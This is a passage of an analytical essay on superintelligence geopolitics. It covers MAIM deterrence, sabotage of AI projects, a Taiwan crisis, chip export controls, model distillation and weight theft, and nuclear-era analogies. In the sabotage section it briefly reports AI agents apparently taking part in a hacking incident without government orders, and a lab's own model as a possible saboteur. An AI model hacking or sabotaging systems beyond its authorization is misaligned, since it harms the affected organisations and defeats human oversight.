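Ambiguity mostly deters behavior that the other side can easily avoid. Russia, for example, can usually keep its jets well away from the point at which NATO might shoot one down. AI labs compete by making their researchers faster, so they can't keep a similar distance from automated research. They would be working near the point that might trigger sabotage every day, and the most successful lab would probably be nearest to it.

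Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or collecting enough of them in data centers to develop frontier AI. Outsiders could check these activities far more easily. But both countries already have large AI industries, so the threat would apply to things they have been doing for years. He acknowledges that drawing the line there would also delay many of AI's benefits.

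### Seeing it in time

Since satellites can't show what a data center's chips are doing, a company could switch them from serving customers to automated research overnight without a rival noticing. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. (AI Frontiers published this although Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief.)

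The rival also needs time to respond. Abecassis cites the possibility that recursive self-improvement could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. MAIM works best when progress is moderately fast. Delaney points out in a later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, that if progress is too fast, China won't have time to react, but if it is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

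Even a well-informed rival could misjudge what it saw. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies might accurately report that an American lab had automated its research, but their superiors might not think it mattered.

Abecassis also identified a circular problem with inspections. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But the threat is credible only if the state can tell when the other side has crossed the line, and it might need inspections to do so. Spying may help a government get started, since it could make a rough threat based on what its spies found and then bargain for better information.

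Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes an early or mistaken attack more likely. They blame this on racing to superintelligence and say MAIM would reduce it. That is a fair defense of the theory, but it doesn't help a government decide whether an alarming report is true. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that getting to AGI faster might improve stability, because the ambiguous period beforehand makes miscalculation more likely. Her argument assumes that somebody is still in control at the end of that period, the assumption that people worried about loss of control doubt most.

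### Doing damage that lasts

Developers watch a model's performance closely and save copies during training, so Abecassis expects they could usually restore an earlier version after sabotage. Destroying hardware would set them back further, but he notes that even Stuxnet damaged only a small share of Iran's centrifuges, and AI chips are spread among different owners and sites. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could do more lasting harm by cutting off the supply of chips, perhaps for years.

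When computing power is growing this fast, the supply of new chips matters a great deal because deliveries can quickly replace destroyed ones. If OpenAI's stock of chips kept quadrupling every year and an attack destroyed all of it, new deliveries would restore the original total in about six months. Replacing half the stock would take about three and a half months. (After *t* years at this rate, deliveries total 4*ᵗ* − 1 times the original stock, so the company has replaced a lost share *f* when 4*ᵗ* = 1 + *f*.) These estimates assume that the company has somewhere to put the new chips, and recovery would take longer if the attack also wrecked buildings and power equipment.

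Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind in 2025, so even a six-month setback could let a close rival catch up. It would do little for a country several years behind, which would have to keep attacking.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised a harder objection in 2025. They argued that a state would lose its project whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was attacked. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the state might as well continue, since the attack might never come or might fail. In the earlier illustrative example, the leading state sometimes stopped because it valued a mutual stop at 0.7 and a wrecked project at only 0.2. If it valued both at 0.2, threatening only the project would not persuade it to stop.

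A rival could give a state more reason to stop its project by stopping its own, or by threatening targets beyond the project if the state continues. Abecassis expects that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would need the second method, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. This method is more dangerous because the rival would be threatening a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money and time protecting its data centers, and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. They still don't expect any state to race at all costs. But a threat that makes racing slower and more expensive would achieve much less than the original paper described, which was a world in which no power would dare to try for a monopoly.

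### Facing retaliation

The rival must also expect the leading state to retaliate. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war, particularly if their sabotage involved missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the same American policy shows ambiguous threats can work, because no rival has shut down the American power grid to find out exactly what would trigger a response. But the policy is better evidence for deterrence in general than for MAIM, because if it has stopped China from attacking American infrastructure, it might also stop China from attacking American data centers.

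Critics at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence, and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect other governments to come to agree, just as they came to accept mutual assured destruction (MAD), which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That could happen, but people accepted MAD only after seeing what atomic bombs did to two cities. Bombing a data center today would be an act of war against what is still considered normal business.

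Governments already tolerate a good deal of hacking, so a threat of more cyberattacks is easy to believe. Missile strikes would do more damage, but a threat to launch them is much harder to believe, since retaliation could destroy the attacker's own cities. So the threats a rival could most credibly make are probably too weak to stop a determined project.

### Holding back when nobody crosses the line

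A leading state gains nothing by staying below the line if its rival sabotages it anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign labs and prepare to disrupt them, even when the stakes are low. A defender of the original paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, said that stealing model weights is arguably a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two countries. By that standard, China may have been maiming American labs for years, and American officials might reasonably question whether holding back would gain them anything.

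Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a threat. A hacker with secret access to a lab can cause serious damage, but only until the lab finds out and closes the gap. To make the threat convincing, the hacker's government may have to reveal some of what it can do, which could help the lab find that gap. If the government says nothing, the lab may blame the damage on bad luck. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. Anonymous sabotage might discourage investment generally, but a government can't negotiate with an attacker it hasn't identified.

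AI systems are now another possible source of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues cite two August 2026 reports, by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR, on a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. If AI agents can take part in hacking without a government ordering it, a lab whose training run fails may not know whether the cause was an ordinary bug, Chinese hackers or its own model. Rendall and colleagues add that a government could enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. AI may also improve cyber defense, so neither side could be sure that the access it had to the other's systems last year would still work.

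### The threat in each direction

MAIM is supposed to be mutual, but the United States and China are not equally easy to threaten.

| What the threat needs | China threatening an American project | The United States threatening a Chinese project |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Labs with weak security and much public reporting | Less public reporting, but probably fewer large sites |
| Lasting damage | Many sites and steady deliveries of new chips | About a tenth of the world's AI compute, and slow replacement |
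| Pressure short of an attack | Withholding minerals and electrical parts | Tightening controls on chips |
| Willingness to face retaliation | The larger American nuclear arsenal | A smaller Chinese arsenal that could still destroy American cities |
| A believable promise to hold back | China might use a pause to catch up | The United States might use its larger stock of chips to pull ahead afterward |

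The United States is in a better position to threaten a Chinese project than China is to threaten an American one, mainly because China would struggle to replace lost chips. This weakens MAIM as a restraint on the United States, the country more likely to lead. Delaney suggests that because Russia can't compete in AI, it might have more reason than China to attack an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing American models.

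Dispersed training would worsen the imbalance. Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers could spread a training run across many sites or move it underground. An American national project would probably have to use many sites anyway. Cheaper training would help both countries hide smaller runs.

### What happens in exercises

Researchers have explored parts of this in Intelligence Rising, a game in which players typically form four teams representing governments, such as the United States and China, and AI companies. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying very powerful AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers have become more worried about this over time. The companies tend to stress safety when they talk to governments but neglect it in their own work. These findings come from the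 observations of people who ran 43 games over four years, not from a controlled experiment.

In the exercises Abecassis knew, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. He had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development completely, though he warns that the sample is small. This looks more like routine mutual sabotage than the deterrence Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described, because neither side persuades the other to stop.

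In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants advise the US government on how to respond to news about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to mean. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. In a real crisis, officials might therefore argue about definitions while those most afraid of delay pressed for action.

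These games probably overstate how readily governments would attack. The organizers tell players that very powerful AI is coming or has arrived, whereas real leaders might not believe it. Players also know that nobody will die if they launch a missile. The games are more useful for showing what kinds of action people think of once they accept the premise, and covert sabotage seems to be one they think of easily.

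### How likely an attack is

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that it will attack in ways that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he estimates a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as predicted. The result would be 15% if every estimate were ten percentage points lower, and 39% if every estimate were ten points higher.

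On the same figures, the first two steps alone give a 42% chance of Chinese attacks that cause a serious delay. More worryingly, in about 17% of all cases those attacks happen and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney counts cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage as attacks, so this isn't a 17% chance of nuclear war. Still, on these numbers, the threat works only about one and a half times as often as it leads to a confrontation that neither side has agreed to end.

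Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to start such a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

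That second finding is a problem for MAIM, which mostly concerns attacks by the state that is behind. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might have better weapons, while its rival would still be vulnerable. If Burdette and Demelash are right, China may have more to fear from what the United States would do to a Chinese project after getting AGI than from its own decision about whether to attack.

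The two estimates are closer than they seem. Delaney's includes a sustained hacking campaign, which could happen without a war. Delaney also estimates what China would do if it already expected to lose its power, and Burdette and Demelash treat such expectations as one of the factors that determine the risk. The newsletter Import AI, quoting their paper, lists the main variables as the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to stay ahead.

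Import AI points out that explaining the power of advanced AI to governments may make an attack more likely. This problem is worse for MAIM, which can't restrain the leading state unless both governments take superintelligence very seriously. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should make China more concerned about superintelligence, but convincing China of the danger would also make it more likely to attack if the threat failed.

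For now, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking this way. Mazarr observed in early 2026 that American officials assumed they could stay ahead and that, by most accounts, Chinese experts did not expect to fall decisively behind. A year earlier, Abecassis had asked why, if MAIM was the default, states weren't already threatening each other's AI projects. States probably don't yet believe anyone is close enough to a strategic monopoly to justify the risk.

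### Whether to leave data centers exposed

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would back this up by hiding, dispersing and defending data centers, improving intelligence, and keeping the United States from falling far behind. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". He thinks MAIM has the logic of the Cold War backward, because each side's inability to destroy the other's forces in a first strike kept the peace. He and his colleagues fear that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

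*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar proposal. It also draws on the Cold War and aims to make the American AI industry so resilient that attacking it would be pointless. Mueller had earlier mentioned the opposite idea of reassuring China by leaving American facilities vulnerable.

MAIM and an American race call for contradictory approaches to data centers. According to Delaney, people who prefer MAIM should build in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, while people who prefer the race should harden the data centers and threaten severe retaliation against anyone who attacks them.

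Resilience makes more sense if power shifts slowly. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others, so that no single moment gives one country control of the world. A well-protected American AI industry might then be no more alarming than a well-protected power grid. But if an intelligence explosion gave the United States a large lead in a few months, those defenses would only convince China that it could no longer stop the project. China might also attack before the defenses were finished. Hendrycks and Khoja say a rival that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions.

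Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, rated the risk of war as high both for an American national project and for a world in which states restrain each other with threats of sabotage. They rated the risk of loss of control as high for the national project but only medium under threats of sabotage, because development would be slower. They favor an international halt over either. If they are right, MAIM's advantage is delay, and its value depends heavily on whether governments use the extra time to agree on something safer. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe MAIM as a way to hold off superintelligence for some years while states develop ways to verify each other's behavior.

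### Taiwan

An attack on AI infrastructure may be most likely to happen as part of a war over Taiwan, rather than because of a decision about AI. China claims the island, and American AI depends on its chip and packaging plants. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

If China started to inspect or turn back ships going to Taiwan for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, chip deliveries to the United States would slow or stop. American officials who believed they were in a race might see this as an attack on their AI program, and Beijing would find it hard to prove otherwise. The United States might send warships to escort cargo, and the two navies could end up shooting at each other. If they did, military planners would start looking at data centers that ran the other side's intelligence and weapons systems, and could target them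 for ordinary military reasons even if they knew nothing about intelligence recursion.

Losing Taiwan's output would also do more damage than most direct attacks. The United States had perhaps 14 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 and may have 43 million at the end. If all deliveries had stopped for the year, it would still have only 14 million. If someone had destroyed every American AI chip on January 1 but deliveries had continued, it could have ended the year with about twice as many, 29 million, provided there was somewhere to install them.

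Beijing might see a blockade of Taiwan as a safer way to slow an American project than a missile strike on American soil. A blockade would also hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, because export controls already keep most of the best chips from China. But it would be extremely risky, because China's economy depends on trade that a war would interrupt. The chips already installed in the United States would also keep working, so if Washington were only a few months from superintelligence, cutting off next year's supply would come too late.

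A Taiwan crisis could also prompt Washington to start the project China feared. Beijing would then see American labs merging and data centers going under military guard while the two countries' forces were already facing each other. This would weaken the usual objection that striking an American data center is unthinkable. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure inside the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

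## How a weaker state tries to avoid dependence

If neither demands nor threats of sabotage stop the leading state, a weaker state has to prepare for its rival's success. States faced a similar problem after 1945. Some built their own nuclear weapons, often with stolen designs or smuggled parts, and others bargained with raw materials or relied on an ally's arsenal for protection. Each of these responses has a counterpart in AI.

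A system somewhat worse than the best one can protect a weaker state if the leading state withholds its AI, but it could be nearly useless if the leading state uses superintelligence against the weaker one. Speed also matters. Forecasts of how long an intelligence explosion would last range from days to years, so a reasonable test is whether a response would work within a year.

### Soviet and Chinese crash programs

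Soviet physicists had been studying the bomb on a small scale since 1943. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the work under a special committee led by Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, and gave it first claim on the country's resources. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

The Soviet Union built its atomic bomb just after losing around 27 million people in the Second World War. The CIA estimated in 1950 that the bomb program employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, far more than the Manhattan Project at its peak. Many of them were prisoners. The Soviet Union knew of little uranium on its own territory in 1945, so it mined ore in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Its plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water.

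China began its bomb program with Soviet help and then lost that help. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make more. It withdrew the promise in June 1959 and called its experts home the following year. Chinese leaders continued alone, during a famine that killed tens of millions, and tested a bomb in October 1964. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai put the cost at 10.7 billion yuan over ten years, about as much as China's entire defense budget for 1957 and 1958. The Soviet designs and equipment that had already arrived for the uranium plant at Lanzhou saved China a lot of time.

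The Soviet atomic bomb program had a fixed target. It only had to match what the Americans had achieved by 1945, because even a few crude bombs would make attacking the Soviet Union much more dangerous. An AI program also has a fixed target if its purpose is to keep hospitals and banks running during an embargo. But a program meant to prevent a strategic monopoly would have to catch up with a leader that kept improving, and that would improve fastest during an intelligence explosion.

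### China's chip program

China's closest equivalent today is its effort to make advanced chips without foreign machines. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints them on silicon with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. It has never sold one to a customer in China, and since 2018 the US government has pressed the Dutch government to block such sales.

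Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine early that year. People who knew about the project compared it to the Manhattan Project themselves. Huawei helps coordinate thousands of engineers at firms and state institutes. Former ASML employees work in the laboratory under false names. China's wider recruitment drive for chip experts offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk.

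The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. A year later, both dates look optimistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still made no chips by August 2026. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a Shanghai startup presented a separate 15-watt EUV light source in October. ASML needed about 250 watts for mass production.

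The startup promises a commercial product in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes experts who doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. One of them suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. China should be faster, because it knows that the method works and has hired people who used it. But even if China took half as long as ASML, it would finish around 2034.

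China has made more progress with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast that China would make the best DUV machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. According to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), the news site The Information reported a month later that a state-backed company had begun mass production. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. But James estimates that China makes five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, so the forecast could still be right.

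China's AI chip industry has grown so far, but it is still falling further behind. Huawei expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes this year will provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's will provide as much as 23 million. Huawei's strongest chip does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Many of Huawei's earlier chips also contained stockpiled Taiwanese processors and Korean memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

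Chips are harder than bombs in one important way, the quantity a country needs. A few kilograms of plutonium made the Soviet Union a nuclear power, but China has to make millions of excellent chips every year to train large models. Its chip program could well protect it from an embargo in the 2030s, but if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, the program will come too late to prevent an American monopoly.

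### Copying the leader

Copying a rival's design is much quicker than developing one. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki, whose design Klaus Fuchs had described in detail. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but Beria wanted the one that had already worked. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It couldn't save more because the slowest work was finding uranium and building reactors, which the Soviets had to do themselves.

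The most common way to copy an AI model is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, then trains its own model on the answers. This requires only ordinary customer access. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China reported that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks (which hide where a request comes from) to distill American models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation.

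The committees want Congress to act against China, so their conclusion needs support from other sources. People familiar with the Chinese companies provide some. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI (also called Zhipu) missed its November target for a new flagship model. One of these people blamed the delay partly on American labs' better defenses against distillation. But Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is roughly true, Chinese labs are also contributing ideas of their own.

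Distillation works as a defense only when the leader lets outsiders use its models. A secret national project would have no customers, so a weaker state could learn nothing by asking its models questions.

Spies could steal the weights instead. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could transfer in under seven hours. The thief would still need chips to run the model. With a tenth of the leader's compute, China could run about a tenth as many copies to do AI research, so it would probably fall behind again. In an intelligence explosion, a stolen model might also be out of date in three months, whereas the bomb design that Fuchs passed on in 1945 was still useful in 1949. To keep up, a weaker state would need spies who could steal each new version, or who understood the methods well enough to pass them on.

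### Getting around export controls

A state that can't make what it needs may be able to buy it. In 1975 the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan left a job in the Netherlands and returned to Pakistan with designs for uranium centrifuges and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan bought many of those parts from European firms, often as individual components, which export rules didn't yet cover. It could probably have assembled a bomb by the late 1980s, and it tested several in 1998.

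The United States could have made Pakistan's enrichment program harder to pursue. It cut off aid over the program in 1979, but restored the aid two years later because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Keeping a technology from a weaker state depends on the stronger state putting that goal ahead of its others for years.

American chip policy has been just as changeable. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China and said it would consider each application, according to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May the bureau confirmed that Chinese-owned companies outside China also needed licenses for advanced chips, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*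 (2026). But a Chinese lab could still rent foreign-owned chips kept outside China and use them over the internet.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for this kind of access when it involves large amounts of computing power. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, one of China's leading labs, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI's flagship could slip into 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months.

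How much American AI compute China can get despite export controls depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. Officials reportedly delayed blacklisting the company for months and acted only after a scandal in November. China also has strong reasons to keep trying. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the U.S.-China commission's latest report found that the Chinese military was still looking for Nvidia chips because Chinese ones weren't good enough.

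Rhodium Group also estimates that if Washington closed off remote access and smuggling and stopped licensing H200s, American compute in 2027 would be 12 times as large as all the compute available to Chinese firms, up from 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how many chips China makes itself.

These ratios are easier to judge as delays. If America's stock of chips triples every year, a country with a sixth of it is where the United States was about 20 months earlier (at that rate, growing sixfold takes 1.63 years). A country with a twelfth is about 27 months behind. Halving the country's share adds less than eight months to the delay, which would matter little in a slow race but could be decisive if the last stage lasts a year.

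Chinese models are usually estimated to be six months behind American ones, not 20, and the House committees say that even six months is too high for hacking. In September an American lab reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Copying and efficient methods together seem to have saved Chinese labs about a year, about as much time as spies are thought to have saved Stalin's atomic bomb project.

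### Minerals as leverage

A weaker state can also discourage the leader from cutting it off by controlling something the leader needs. Britain tried this after the Second World War with uranium from the Belgian Congo, which was then the best source in the world and Britain's best bargaining asset. Wartime agreements gave Britain a claim to half the ore and a say over any American use of the bomb. In January 1948 Britain gave up that say and let the United States have all the Congolese ore for the next two years, in return for a promise of technical information. Britain couldn't enforce the promise, and the Americans shared much less than the British had hoped.

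China has more leverage in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). On September 29, 2025, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Within another month, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* explains.

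This response worked faster than any other described here. But Beijing only got one new rule suspended, while the main chip controls stayed in place, and a year later Washington imposed the rule on overseas data centers anyway. Rhodium Group still expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep the United States from enforcing its controls as strictly as it could.

Leverage over supplies such as rare earths weakens with use. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian mine and recycled more, and within about a decade had cut China's share of its supply from around 90% to around 60%. Like a blockade of Taiwan, an embargo would also come too late if an American project were already in an intelligence explosion. It might frighten investors and politicians, but existing data centers would keep running.

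### Open models and their users

A state can also gain leverage by making other countries depend on it. The United States did this with nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s, when it sold reactors that ran on enriched uranium and was the main supplier of the fuel. In 1974 it stopped accepting new orders for enrichment because its plants were full. Customers in Europe and elsewhere turned to the Soviet Union or to enrichment plants that European governments were building, and Washington lost much of its influence over those customers.

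The House committees think China is doing something similar with open-weight models. American companies adopt them because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. The committees say state-backed funds help Chinese developers bear heavy losses in the meantime. Their evidence of intent is the State Council's call for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" and a reference by researchers at a state academy to "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered keeping its most advanced models at home.

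Both committees are parties to this dispute. Their Republican chairmen want American companies to use American models, and the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, accuses China of trying to get those companies "addicted". Their comparison with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to remove, is also weaker than it looks, because by their own account replacing an AI model can take months of work, whereas removing Huawei's equipment has taken years.

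Open weights are also poor tools for blackmail because a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it indefinitely. Beijing could withhold the next version, which would matter if models were improving quickly. A hidden flaw in a widely used model could be more dangerous than a refusal to supply. But the committees' evidence fits ordinary commercial motives almost as well. A company with few chips can't serve the world from its own data centers, so it may as well let customers run its models on their own hardware.

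For China, the most dependable benefit of competing through open models may be that export controls don't apply to them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the controls limit the hardware China can build but don't stop its models from spreading. Third countries can also use open models to become less dependent on the United States. None of this would protect China from a superintelligence that the United States kept to itself.

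### Nuclear insurance

A country that can't match its rival's AI could try to make sure its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. China is expanding its arsenal, which the Pentagon estimated at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and a little over 600 by 2024, and expects to exceed 1,000 by 2030. China had several reasons for the buildup, including American missile defenses, and there is no good public evidence that fear of superintelligence was one of them. But it shows roughly how fast a rich nuclear power can add weapons.

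Adding warheads does less to protect a weaker state's deterrent if an attacker could disable them all at once. Suppose a superintelligent first strike had a 99% chance of destroying each weapon. On average, 6 of 600 warheads would survive, or 10 of 1,000. Either number might be enough to deter an attack, since a single warhead could destroy much of a city. But this calculation assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others. If the attacker could disable the command network, it might stop every weapon, and the extra 400 would add nothing. A smaller force with different kinds of launchers and separate communications could be safer than a large uniform one.

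Digging silos takes a couple of years and building submarines takes longer, so a state would have to start early. In a crisis it could still send more submarines to sea, scatter its mobile launchers and plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. These steps take only days or weeks, but they make a false alarm more likely to start a nuclear war, especially if the state suspects that AI has tampered with its sensors.

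Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. These weapons could deter an invasion, but not a gradual loss of markets and influence to a much richer country.

### Britain and France

States sometimes fear depending on an ally almost as much as on an enemy. Britain merged its bomb project with the American one during the war, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. Most members of Congress knew nothing of this when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made it illegal to share bomb secrets with any foreign country, including Britain.

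British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin had reportedly said he didn't want any successor to be talked to the way the American secretary of state had just talked to him. Britain was nearly bankrupt and still rationing food, but some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and it tested a bomb in October 1952.

Britain's nuclear weapons program mainly helped it get better terms from the United States, on which it still depended. The United States resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain soon gave up its own long-range missile and bought American ones, and its submarines still carry American missiles. British governments insist that only they could order a launch, but the force would be hard to maintain for long without American help.

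In 1956 the United States forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt, and many French officials concluded that the Americans might desert them again. France tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. President Charles de Gaulle doubted that the Americans would sacrifice New York for Paris, and he built nuclear-armed aircraft, missiles and submarines that France could use without their permission. In the 1960s France spent as much as half of its military equipment budget on nuclear weapons.

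French strategists called their nuclear policy deterrence of the strong by the weak. France couldn't win a war against the Soviet Union, but it could do enough damage that conquering France wouldn't be worth it. A weaker nuclear force can deter a stronger one because even a few bombs can destroy cities. There's no similar reason to think that a weaker AI could deter a superintelligence. It could still keep essential services running, and it could help the country negotiate with an ally. Britain found that a country with something of its own to contribute can get better terms.

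### Europe and the middle powers

The European Union plans to build AI "gigafactories", large computing centers that European companies and researchers could use. As of November 2026, it planned seven for about €30 billion in total, roughly what SpaceXAI spent on Colossus 2 alone. European labs could use the centers to train good models for European purposes, and a foreign supplier would find it hard to cut off access to those models. But the gigafactories won't let Europe compete for superintelligence if the leading American labs keep quadrupling their compute every year. The chips will probably be mostly American designs, so an American embargo could also stop the centers from expanding.

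Europe's better asset may be its position in the supply chain. Nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, which depend on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. South Korea dominates memory production, Japan supplies essential materials and equipment, and Taiwan makes the chips. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together rather than deal with the great powers one at a time. The countries that supply the chip industry could agree, for example, to supply the United States only if it guaranteed them access to the AI it built.

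These countries would have real leverage over the supply of new chips. But ASML's machines contain important American parts, including light sources made in California, so Washington could retaliate directly. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also rely on American forces for protection against China or North Korea. Washington would surely remind each of them of this separately, and the coalition would have to hold together under that pressure. Taiwan in particular would be taking an enormous risk.

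The coalition would also have to form before the crisis, because its members would need time to agree on what they wanted, pass laws and persuade their companies to give up sales. A threat to withhold machines could influence an American government planning a five-year project, but would have little effect on one that expected to finish in five months.

### Accepting dependence

Most countries never tried to build a nuclear bomb. West Germany and Japan could have afforded one but accepted American protection instead, and both eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This saved them a great deal of money and avoided frightening their neighbors, but they had to trust that an American president would risk a nuclear war for them.

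Joining a stronger country's AI system is the quickest option for a weaker state. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition whose members, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, promised to cooperate on securing AI supply chains. The coalition shows that many rich countries would rather join an American system than build a separate one, though membership doesn't guarantee them a share of superintelligence.

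The main danger of depending on a protector is that it will change its mind. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, in the middle of a war, to pressure its government. A country that ran its army and its tax system on American AI would be far more exposed to a cutoff like this. American protection has also been credible partly because the United States benefited from having bases, markets and partners abroad, and an ally can't be sure that a president with a superintelligence would still need allies.

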